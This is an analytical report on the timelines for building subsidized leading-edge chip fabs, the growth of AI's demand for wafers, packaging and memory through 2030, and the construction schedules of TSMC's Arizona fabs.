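# Will subsidized chip fabs in the US, Europe and Japan open in time to matter for AI?

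## From investment decision to working AI chip: the steps and how long they take

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips. Most of the world's advanced chips come from fabs in Taiwan. Most of those fabs belong to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. Since 2022, the United States, the European Union and Japan have offered chipmakers large subsidies to build such fabs there. Demand for the chips that train and run AI systems has grown faster than companies can build factories. Some forecasters also expect transformative AI within a few years, meaning AI that changes the economy or the pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution.

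A subsidized fab could open on schedule and still be too late to matter for AI, or open in time but add too little capacity. The lead time for a new fab, from the decision to invest to usable output, is several years. People who disagree about whether a project is "on time" are often referring to different stages of that process.

### The three subsidy programs

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 includes $39 billion for building, modernizing or expanding US fabs, according to *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Department of Commerce awards the money project by project, mostly as grants. Companies can also claim a tax credit, which began at 25% of what they spend on a fab and its equipment. Congress raised it to 35% in 2025.

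The European Chips Act entered into force in September 2023. Its headline figure is €43 billion of public and private investment by 2030, but only about €3.3 billion of that comes from the EU budget, largely for research and pilot lines. Subsidies for fabs come from national governments. EU law normally restricts such subsidies, so the most important instrument is the European Commission's power to approve national aid for a type of fab that Europe does not yet have.

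Japan has no single equivalent. Since 2022 its economy ministry has used a law on 5G networks, amended in December 2021, to cover up to half the capital cost of approved fabs, on condition that they keep producing for at least ten years. In November 2024 the government added a framework of more than ¥10 trillion (roughly $65 billion) in grants, state investment and loan guarantees for chips and AI through fiscal 2030.

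Subsidies can change whether and where a company builds a fab, but the company must still complete every step between the investment decision and chip production. In the US, a subsidy can add a step, because a federal grant can trigger a federal environmental review.

### What a fab makes, and what an AI accelerator needs

Chips start as wafers, discs of silicon 300 mm across in modern plants. Over several weeks, machines deposit, pattern and etch layer after layer until the wafer carries dozens or hundreds of identical chips, called dies until they are packaged. Fab capacity is measured in wafers per month. The number of working chips also depends on yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. If a wafer has room for 60 large dies and 45 of them work, the yield is 75%. A new fab usually starts with fewer wafers and a lower yield than it will have later, and both reduce its early output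 of working chips.

A node is a generation of manufacturing process. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2, also called 5, 3 and 2 nanometer (nm), though these labels no longer match any measured size on the chip. For AI, the leading edge means the 5 nm class and newer, because current AI accelerators, the chips built to train or run AI models, use those nodes. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing power, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors use TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, which are variants of the 5 nm class. Google's TPUv6 and Amazon's Trainium2 use 5 nm, and AMD's MI350 and Google's TPUv7 use 3 nm. Epoch estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's fabrication at these advanced nodes.

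A finished accelerator has three main inputs: a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The logic die does the arithmetic. HBM consists of vertically wired stacks of memory dies, which sit next to the logic die and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Memory companies make HBM in their own fabs. Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory into one unit. In TSMC's main version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), machines set the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a base layer with very fine wiring, then mount the whole on a substrate that connects to the circuit board. Most of the subsidized fabs at issue make logic wafers, which can't become finished accelerators without HBM and advanced packaging.

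A fab's manufacturing equipment sits in a dust-free space called a cleanroom. A company cannot add capacity without cleanroom space, even if it can buy more machines. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a four-level building in which three levels support the cleanroom. It says the typical fab has about 1,200 production tools, costs about $10 billion and takes three to five years to complete. Leading-edge fabs now cost more. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs, put the figure at over $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the facility, in a talk reported by the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. Such a plant can have 40,000 square meters of cleanroom and 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections to power, gases, water or exhaust. Air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water make up close to two-thirds of the facility's cost, according to an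 analysis by the newsletter Construction Physics reported in Quartz (2026).

### The steps in order

**Permits and design** take about 12 to 18 months for a large fab in the US, though the range is wide. State and local governments issue most environmental permits; the federal Environmental Protection Agency issues less than 5% of them, according to CSIS. The Clean Air Act was the main obstacle identified in a 2017 White House advisory report. Its permits can take 12 to 18 months for large projects. A full environmental impact statement under federal law would take far longer. These statements took an average of 4.5 years across 1,276 projects of all kinds between 2010 and 2018. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) cited that figure as a warning before the CHIPS Act passed.

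That warning is now partly outdated. In August 2022 Congress made fabs eligible for FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates the agencies and sets a review timetable, and in October 2024 a further law exempted many subsidized fabs from the federal review, though not from state and local permits.

**Building.** Fabs have historically taken one and a half to two and a half years to go from groundbreaking to first production, depending on the country. That includes building the shell and cleanroom and the equipment work that follows. The scale of the project explains much of this time. According to Exyte, a large fab requires 30 to 40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of steel reinforcement and 5,600 miles of cable.

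**Tool move-in.** The manufacturing equipment arrives once enough of the cleanroom is ready. A single extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, ships in 40 freight containers, according to its maker, ASML. Engineers then connect and calibrate each tool.

**Qualification.** The fab next runs test wafers until the process gives stable results at an acceptable yield, and customers check that their own designs work on it. Companies seldom publish separate durations for move-in and qualification, but together they can take more than a year. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026 and plans volume production there for the third quarter of 2027. For a brand-new node, qualification alone takes about that long. TSMC schedules "risk production" of its next node, A14, for 2027 and volume production for 2028.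 In risk production, customers order wafers before the process is fully qualified and accept that some may be unusable.

**Volume production and ramp.** Volume production begins when the fab starts making chips for sale in quantity. Companies announce this milestone more often than any other, and it comes well before full output. Between the two, during the ramp, the company installs more tools in phases and raises the yield.

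C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave a rule of thumb for these last steps when an analyst asked about new competitors on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He said it takes "two to three years to build a new fab" and "another one to two years to ramp it up", for a total of three to five years to full output. Wei has an interest in making rivals' plans look slow, but he used the same rule to explain why TSMC itself could not relieve the shortage sooner.

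TSMC's 2 nm node, N2, shows how gradual a ramp can be, even in Taiwan. High-volume manufacturing began in the fourth quarter of 2025, but the node did not appear in the company's breakdown of wafer revenue for the first quarter of 2026. Its share reached 3% in the second quarter, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and 8% in the third, three quarters after volume production began, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Revenue lags production, so these shares somewhat understate early output. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, expects 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

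**From wafer to accelerator.** The last delay, between making the logic die and shipping the accelerator, is roughly 16 weeks by Epoch AI's estimate. CoWoS packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before shipment, with the HBM on hand by the time it begins. Epoch treats these lags as uncertain ranges. At the central values, a wafer made at a new fab in March ships in a finished product around July.

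These timelines assume that the manufacturing process already exists, as it does for TSMC's overseas fabs, which copy processes already running in Taiwan. Any company that also has to develop a new process, including a newcomer, needs longer. Wei told investors in July 2026 that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it "now takes five to seven years".

### How long fabs have taken, by country

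The best historical data come from VerWey's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. Worldwide, they took an average of 682 days, a little under two years, from the start of construction to the start of production. The table compares these figures with Exyte's estimates.

| Region | VerWey: construction start to production, 1990–2020 | Same measure, 2010–2020 | Exyte: permits and design to first wafer production |
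|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 days (20 months) | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days (21 months) | 642 days (21 months) | about 20 months (one fab, starting point not stated) |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 days (23 months) | – | 34 months (Europe) |
| China | 701 days (23 months) | 675 days (22 months) | – |
| Americas | 736 days (24 months) | 918 days (30 months), US only | 38 months (US) |
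| Southeast Asia | 781 days (26 months) | – | – |

The 736-day figure covers all of the Americas, although Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* gives it as the US figure. In the US alone, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, and this trend matters more than the long-run average. The 2010s average is based on only 22 fabs. The sample also mixes small plants on old nodes with large advanced ones, and the US built no fab for 100,000 or more wafers a month in those thirty years, while China built 32. The averages are therefore a rough guide to how long a $20 billion leading-edge fab takes today.

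Exyte's numbers are higher for the West mainly because Exyte counts from permitting and design, while VerWey counts from groundbreaking. For the US, Exyte's 38 months is only eight more than VerWey's 30 for the 2010s, yet Clean Air Act permits alone can take 12 to 18 months. Exyte must therefore be assuming that some of the paperwork overlaps with other steps, or that construction is faster now than in the 2010s, so 38 months is not a worst case.

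The Taiwanese figure is weaker. Blaschitz showed a single very large fab, owned by an unnamed US company, that was built in about 20 months. That is close to VerWey's Taiwanese average from groundbreaking, so the 20 months may well leave out permits and design. If so, Blaschitz's claim that a Western fab "takes twice the time" compares periods that cover different steps. Measured from groundbreaking in both places, US fabs of the 2010s still took nine months (about 43%) longer than Taiwanese ones.

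TSMC's current plans suggest that it is still building fabs in Taiwan as quickly as before. In July 2026 TSMC listed one new 3 nm fab for Taiwan. By mid-October it had added a second, also in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Production would therefore start roughly 15 to 20 months after TSMC's October call, although the company may have started preparing the site earlier.

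VerWey and Blaschitz also differ on why US construction is slow. VerWey mainly blames regulation, but his measure starts after most of the permits are in hand, so permitting can account for only part of those 918 days. Blaschitz points to the experience of Taiwanese contractors, who build fabs all the time, work from drawings with half the detail that Western contractors need, and have suppliers who know the job. This explanation fits the period after groundbreaking better, and it implies that a company's second or third fab in the same place should go faster than its first.

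### A fab decided in January 2027

Suppose a company decides in January 2027 to build a leading-edge fab on a new site for a process it already runs elsewhere. We can use Exyte's durations to estimate when production starts, Wei's one to two years for the length of the ramp, and Epoch's 16 weeks for when the first accelerators are finished.

| Milestone | US | Europe | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of production | March 2030 | November 2029 | September 2028 |
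| First accelerators ship | about July 2030 | about March 2030 | about January 2029 |
| Full output | March 2031 to March 2032 | November 2030 to November 2031 | September 2029 to September 2030 |

The American fab starts production a year and a half after the Taiwanese one and reaches full output in 2031 or 2032. These dates are probably somewhat early, because Exyte measures the time until a fab can start making wafers, which may be before qualification is complete and customers accept the product. If the US permits take 12 to 18 months and construction then goes at the pace of the 2010s, production starts between July 2030 and January 2031 instead. The Taiwanese dates may also be early, because they are based on one fast project whose timeline may not include permits.

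A company can save time if it already has a site with permits, or a finished shell waiting for tools. The fastest ways to add capacity need no new building. TSMC is converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to make 3 nm wafers, and is trying to get more wafers out of the fabs it has. Both approaches depend on existing cleanrooms, which are mostly in Taiwan. A government that wants much more leading-edge output at home before 2030 depends largely on decisions that companies made by 2026.

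Announcements tend to blur these dates. A company can say that a fab has "opened" when the building is complete, when the first tool arrives, when the first test wafer comes out or when volume production begins. At each of these points, the plant is making only a fraction of its planned output, or nothing. If the building for the US fab in the example were ready 14 months before production, about the interval TSMC plans in Arizona, the opening ceremony could take place in January 2029. The first accelerators with the fab's chips would ship a year and a half later, and the fab would reach its announced capacity two to three years after the ceremony.

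## How much leading-edge silicon AI needs through 2030

A fab that reaches full output in 2031 is late only if AI needs its wafers before then. Published growth rates for AI hardware range from about 1.6x to 5x a year, mostly because they measure different things.

### Growth rates that measure different things

Compute is the amount of calculation a chip can do or a task uses. The compute used in the largest training runs, in which a lab turns data into a finished model, has grown about fivefold each year. Using figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI thought this growth could continue for another one to two years.

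The world's installed AI compute has grown more slowly than the compute used in training runs. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that installed compute had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, to more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. Training compute can grow faster than the installed stock for a few years because a lab can give more of its chips to one run or train for longer.

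Fabs have to supply new accelerators, and the compute in those shipments must also grow 3.3 times a year if the total stock is to keep growing at the same pace. The dollar value of shipments grows more slowly. AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's $122 billion revenue in 2025, or a little over $20 billion. On its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC forecast that this revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, roughly a tenfold rise over five years. In July 2026 Wei said growth was stronger than that but gave no new number.

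The table compares these rates with the growth of TSMC's capacity. The packaging figure comes from Epoch AI's year-end estimates. The wafer capacity figures are those an analyst cited on the July call from a chart TSMC showed at a 2026 symposium. Wei replied that the plans were now bigger.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5 times | since 2020 |
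| World's installed AI compute | 3.3 times | since 2022 |
| TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity | about 2 times | 2024 to 2025 |
| TSMC's 2 nm capacity | about 1.7 times | 2026 to 2028, planned |
| TSMC's revenue from AI accelerators | almost 1.6 times | 2024 to 2029, forecast |
| TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity | about 1.25 times | 2022 to 2027, partly planned |

Older projections for 2030 have dated quickly. In 2024 Epoch estimated that chipmakers could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. If the total stock for all uses keeps growing 3.3 times a year, it would pass 100 million in 2027. Epoch's *AI in 2030* report (2025) projected that training compute could keep growing on trend to 2030, with clusters that cost hundreds of billions of dollars and draw gigawatts of power. That projection extrapolates what is feasible if investment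 continues, and Epoch's work on lead times points to slower growth.

### Wafers and compute per wafer

Compute can grow much faster than the number of wafers because each wafer carries more compute than it used to. The relationship is a simple product:

growth in compute = growth in AI wafers × growth in compute per wafer

Compute per wafer rises when a new node fits more transistors on each die, when designers use those transistors better, when yield improves, and when chips use numbers with fewer bits, which need less circuitry per calculation.

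Computing power per unit of silicon rises in steps, some of them small. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and its successor, the B200, at about 2,250 trillion. But the B200 has two dies, each about as large as the H100's single die, so the improvement per unit of silicon was only about 14% over roughly two years. Both products are made on 5 nm-class processes. Much of the B200's advantage in practice comes from its support for 4-bit numbers and from faster memory and connections.

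Packaging data give a higher estimate of growth in compute per wafer. Epoch AI put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, so average capacity about doubled between 2024 and 2025. If shipped compute grew 3.3 times, compute per packaging wafer rose about 1.6 times. This is a rough check because it compares a multi-year average of compute growth with one year of capacity growth, and counts packaging wafers instead of logic wafers.

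A gain in compute per wafer of 1.3 to 1.6 times a year seems reasonable over several years that include moves to 3 nm and then 2 nm, though nobody has measured it directly. At that rate, tripling compute in a year would take 1.9 to 2.3 times as many wafers.

Besides building new fabs, TSMC can supply those extra wafers by shifting production from phone and PC chips to AI chips, and it is doing so on a large scale in 2026.

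### How the bottleneck moved

In 2025 AI used little of the world's leading-edge wafer supply. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply by value, but only about 12% of 3–5 nm wafers, or about 400,000. Epoch estimated the total supply at 3.2–3.5 million wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by estimated wafer prices and scaling the result up to the whole industry. It then estimated how many chips the four companies sold or held in stock, and converted those into wafers using die sizes and yields.

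Epoch concluded that packaging and memory limited accelerator production in 2025 more than logic wafers did. AI's low share of logic wafers supports this better than its 90% shares of CoWoS packaging and HBM. CoWoS lines and HBM stacks are built mainly for AI accelerators, so AI's share of them would be high even in a glut. Most logic wafers went to other buyers, so AI customers had plenty of room to outbid them for more.

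By March 2026 much of that room had gone, at least on TSMC's 3 nm node, N3. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, named N3 wafers as one of the biggest constraints on AI and estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Nvidia is moving from Blackwell, which is in the 5 nm class, to Rubin, which uses N3. Google's and Amazon's newest accelerators also use N3, as do Nvidia's new server processor and many networking chips.

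The jump from 12% to 60% overstates how much AI's use of wafers has grown, for several reasons:

- Epoch divided by all 3–5 nm wafers, while SemiAnalysis divided by N3 wafers alone.
- Epoch counted accelerators from four companies. SemiAnalysis also counted the processors that run AI servers and the networking chips that connect them.
- Epoch's wafers date from about September 2024 to August 2025, because of the 16-week lag before shipment. Most AI chips still used the 5 nm class then.

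AI's share of leading-edge wafers depends heavily on which total it is measured against. Chiam and colleagues expected smartphones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. AI takes about 60% of N3 output, and phones and ordinary processors together take the rest, so a rough calculation puts total N3 output at no less than 1.1 million wafers and AI's part at no less than 640,000. Those 640,000 wafers would be only about 19% of Epoch's total for 2025. The 640,000 excludes Blackwell, which Nvidia was expected to ship in larger numbers than Rubin in 2026, so AI's use of leading-edge wafers has still grown quickly.

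N3 is close to the limit of how much capacity can be reallocated to AI. Once AI uses 86% of a node's capacity, taking all the rest would increase its supply by only about a sixth. Chiam and colleagues estimated that moving a quarter of the smartphone wafers to AI in 2026 would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. That is six or seven GPUs per wafer, although a wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size, or about 30 Rubin GPUs at two dies each. The estimate therefore looks low if wafer supply is the only constraint.

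The older bottlenecks remain. In March, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS packaging as tight but easing, partly because TSMC sizes its packaging lines to the wafers it expects to have. Four months later, Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed competing packaging from other companies. In October, CoWoS capacity still fell short of demand despite large additions every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. TSMC's customers evidently wanted more wafers and more packaging.

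Memory supply may be harder to fix. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with the generation arriving in 2026. Each accelerator also needs more HBM than before, with Rubin carrying 50% more than the first Blackwell chips. Prices for ordinary memory have risen so far that memory makers earn about as much from it as from HBM, or more, so they have less reason to switch lines to HBM. Extra logic wafers from a subsidized fab will be worth little to AI in a year when HBM is the tighter limit.

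### Why TSMC could not simply add wafers

Chiam and colleagues attribute the N3 shortage to a lack of cleanroom space. They estimate that TSMC will fall short of demand for two years, until about early 2028. In the meantime, TSMC can only get more output from its existing lines. They expected N3 to run above 100% of its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, with some manufacturing steps moved to other fabs.

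TSMC is short of space because it was slow to raise its capital spending. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's annual spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, when it rose to $40.9 billion from $29.8 billion in 2024. TSMC needs roughly two years from starting a fab in Taiwan to making wafers in it, so the 2025 increase can't add much output before 2027.

TSMC's schedule fits that account. The first of its two new 3 nm fabs in Tainan is scheduled for production in the first half of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report with a transcript of the October call. The second follows a year later, and TSMC also plans new 3 nm output in Arizona and Japan in 2027 and 2028. Wei said on the call that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target. N3, which entered production years ago, is an exception.

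On a July 2026 call, an analyst suggested that demand for 3 nm and newer chips was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei would not give a number but called it "a very big gap". On the same call TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans". He had just described how TSMC works with its tool suppliers well in advance, so he was talking about whether it could get the machines it had planned for, not whether the plans would satisfy demand.

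Three months later Huang acknowledged that tools were in tight supply, though he said TSMC had arranged its needs early. The gap between supply and demand was still large. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported that customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, and that Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. TSMC can therefore expand on schedule and still leave customers short.

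Wei's account of demand should be discounted somewhat, because TSMC gains from a reputation for scarcity and its customers have reason to exaggerate their needs when supply is short. Wei acknowledged the customer problem in July, when he said he believed each customer's forecast but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC has sent staff to check how far along data centers are, to avoid making chips that end up in storage. Its decision to spend more is better evidence of demand than its statements about the gap between supply and demand, because TSMC bears the loss if the orders don't come.

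### Do longer lead times slow the growth of compute?

Epoch AI has argued that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer. It reasons that investors do not know what a much larger cluster would earn, so they will probably scale up about tenfold at a time and check the returns from each step before paying for the next. The wait between steps depends on what the company has to build.

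| Lab's investment in compute | Main constraint | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | about 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading an existing fab | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

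From the first row to the last, investment rises tenfold four times and the lead time grows by four to five years, so Epoch's rule of thumb is that each tenfold rise adds about a year. Epoch applied the rule to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

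The five-year delay is less certain than the rule behind it. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch gets 2035 because it lets the delays accumulate as the stock grows. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch's central estimate is eight months per tenfold increase rather than a year, and it says four months is plausible.

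Epoch also gives several reasons why the slowdown could be milder:

- The argument concerns a lab's total stock of compute. Training runs can keep growing faster for a year or two if the lab gives them a larger share.
- Investors may not have to wait for a product's revenue if better benchmarks let them predict it.
- Builders can go much faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, against a typical one to two years.
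- Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and automation might shorten construction.

Spending in 2026 partly tests the idea that investors will be cautious, and that idea has not held up well for the largest technology companies. By March, forecasts of Google's capital spending for the year had roughly doubled, and Chiam and colleagues judged that the big cloud companies would have spent more if they could have bought the chips. TSMC's Wei said in January that when he asked the cloud companies about electricity, they answered that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should solve that first.

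TSMC has behaved more like the investor Epoch describes. Before the company committed to its 2026 budget, Wei spent three to four months asking cloud companies for evidence that AI improved their business, and checked their finances. He said a careless investment on this scale would be "a big disaster". He was satisfied, but he did this three years into the boom, and the resulting fabs will not produce wafers until later.

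The physical part of Epoch's argument looks stronger. Spending rose sharply in 2026, but N3 output could not, because the cleanrooms did not exist. However, Epoch's estimate of four to five years for a new fab fits the US better than Taiwan, because it is based on TSMC's experience in Arizona, average US construction times and an allowance for US permits. TSMC expects to start production at the second new Tainan fab less than two years after announcing it. If most new capacity is built in Taiwan, there will still be a delay, but a shorter one than Epoch assumed.

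### What TSMC is spending to catch up

In January, TSMC planned capital spending of $52–56 billion for 2026, and in July it raised this to $60–64 billion. In October it kept that budget but raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The midpoint of the $60–64 billion range is about 50% more than TSMC spent in 2025 and 61% of what it spent in the previous three years combined. TSMC plans to spend 70–80% of the budget on advanced manufacturing processes and 10–20% on packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

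Capacity will rise less than spending. Wei gave rising tool prices as the second reason for the July increase, after demand. Building 2 nm capacity also costs substantially more than building the same amount at 3 nm, and TSMC expects A14, the node after 2 nm, to cost even more.

TSMC has not given a budget for 2027, but it says spending from 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than in the previous three years. 张 reports 2027 forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs, $90 billion from UBS and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. Even the lowest figure is about a fifth above the midpoint of TSMC's 2026 budget. Because fabs take time to build and ramp up, money spent in 2027 will mostly affect output from 2029 onward. Wafer supply in 2027 and 2028 depends largely on decisions TSMC had made by late 2026.

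Wei expects strong demand until "probably 2029, 2030", though he said it might dip before then. His forecast covers the whole period when the fabs now under construction will be ramping up production.

### How many wafers that means in 2030

The table gives rough estimates of how many leading-edge wafers AI would need in 2030 at three rates of growth in the compute shipped. The estimates are based on accelerators using 400,000 of these wafers in 2025, as Epoch AI's figures imply, and on compute per wafer rising by a factor of 1.3 or 1.6 a year.

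| Growth in compute shipped per year | Wafers in 2030, if compute per wafer grows 1.6 times a year | Wafers in 2030, if it grows 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 million | 3.4 million |
| 2.5 times | 3.7 million | 11 million |
| 3.3 times | 15 million | 42 million |

For comparison, the whole industry made 3.2–3.5 million wafers at these nodes for 2025 products. If output grew by 25% a year, the rate on TSMC's chart for 3 nm and 5 nm, it would reach about 10 million wafers in 2030. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers would still need some of those.

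The recent growth of 3.3 times a year can last until 2030 only if fabs expand far more than anyone has announced or compute per wafer rises much faster. Growth of 2 to 2.5 times a year is more plausible, and is about what TSMC's January forecast implies. If accelerator revenue grows almost 1.6 times a year and wafer prices stay flat, accelerators would use nearly 4 million wafers in 2030. Rising prices would lower that number, while the stronger growth Wei described in July would raise it.

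The lowest figure in the table, 1.2 million wafers, is probably too low. AI was already expected to use at least 640,000 N3 wafers in 2026, including those for server processors and networking, plus the wafers for Blackwell. A requirement of around 3.5 million wafers in 2030 is a better benchmark for the subsidized fabs, and would mean AI using about 260,000 more wafers a month than in 2025.

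## TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's site in north Phoenix is the largest of the subsidized projects. Fab 1 has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, fab 2 should start in the third quarter of 2027, and TSMC is preparing or building three more. Fabs 1 and 2 should reach full output before 2030. Fab 3 might too, but fabs 4 and 5 probably won't.

| Fab | Node | Production dates TSMC has given | Status in December 2026 |
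|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N4 (4 nm) | 2024, then 2025 | In volume production since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| 2 | N3 (3 nm) | 2026, then 2028, then the second half of 2027, now the third quarter of 2027 | Building complete, tools going in |
| 3 | N2 (2 nm) and A16 | By the end of the decade | Under construction, with tools due in September 2027 |
| 4 | N2 and A16 | None | Site preparation began by July 2026 |
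| 5 | Unconfirmed, possibly A14 | None | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 |

A16 is a 2 nm-family process that delivers power through the back of the wafer. A14 is the next full node after N2.

### Fab 1: a slow start and good yields

In May 2020, TSMC announced a $12 billion plan for one fab that would make 20,000 wafers a month on a 5 nm process, with production in 2024. Construction began in spring 2021. In December 2022, President Biden attended a ceremony for the arrival of the first chipmaking equipment (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, 2026). By then TSMC had switched the plan to N4, an improved version of its 5 nm process. It still expected production in 2024 (TSMC, 2022).

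The schedule slipped during tool installation. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told investors that Arizona had too few workers skilled enough to install equipment in a chip plant, and that production would start in 2025. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. NIST, the agency that houses the CHIPS program, lists a production start in the first half of 2025 in its summary of TSMC's federal award.

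TSMC began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, beating its revised date and just meeting the original one. But getting from the first tools to volume production took 22 to 24 months. Wei has said this stage usually takes about a year, according to a news report copied to the industry forum SemiWiki. Some of the extra time was probably ordinary construction, because the building was unfinished when the first tools arrived.

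TSMC had much less trouble with yields than with the schedule. In October 2024 the head of its US business said early yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, Wei made the more modest claim that "the yield or defect density is almost equal to Taiwan". The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* also describes yields as comparable, though the city presumably got this from TSMC. Nobody outside the company and its customers has published yield data.

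The claim is plausible because TSMC copied a mature process at fab 1. It had made 5 nm-class chips in Taiwan since 2020, so its engineers had already removed most sources of defects before production started in Phoenix. TSMC also trained several hundred American engineers at its fabs in Tainan. Fab 1 is therefore good evidence that TSMC can transfer an established process to the US, but it provides little evidence about how quickly an Arizona fab could bring up a process that is still new in Taiwan.

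### Fab 2: earlier than planned, later than promised

In December 2022 TSMC said it had started building fab 2 and would make 3 nm chips there in 2026. In January 2024 it delayed the date to 2027 or 2028, and the federal award listed 2028. In January 2026 TSMC moved production up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged it to hurry (Focus Taiwan, 2026). On the October call Wei narrowed this to the third quarter, slightly ahead of schedule, and said TSMC was already installing tools, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

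TSMC can fairly call fab 2 early against the 2028 date. Against the 2026 date, it will be six to 21 months late.

TSMC had finished the building by January 2026 at the latest. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, reported that the tools were not due until the fourth quarter of 2026. That gap of nine months or more is odd for a company very short of cleanroom space for this node. "Construction complete" may refer only to the structure, as it does in IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Crews would then still have had to fit out the cleanroom and connect its gas, water and power. TSMC may also have ordered the tools for a 2028 start and been unable to get them much sooner.

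If fab 2 takes one to two years to ramp up, which Wei considers normal, it will reach full output between the third quarter of 2028 and the third quarter of 2029.

### Fab 3: when do the tools arrive?

TSMC broke ground on fab 3 in late April 2025, within hours of receiving the permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*. Sources disagree by about a year on when the fab will be ready for equipment. Focus Taiwan's January 2026 report on TSMC's earnings call said installation would begin "later this year". In July, Chen gave the date as September 2027.

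The transcript of the January call supports Chen. Wei said construction of fab 2 was complete and that "tool move-in and installation is planned in 2026". His only comment on fab 3 was that construction had started. Focus Taiwan evidently attached the installation date to the wrong fab, and Construction Owners' *TSMC Expands Arizona Footprint with New Land Purchase* repeated the mistake.

TSMC hasn't given a new production date for fab 3, but the September 2027 date for its first tools allows an estimate. At fab 2, TSMC plans to go from first tools to volume production in 9 to 11 months. At the same pace, fab 3 would start production between June and August 2028. Wei's rule of about a year would put the start around September 2028. If installation went as slowly as at fab 1, production would start between July and September 2029.

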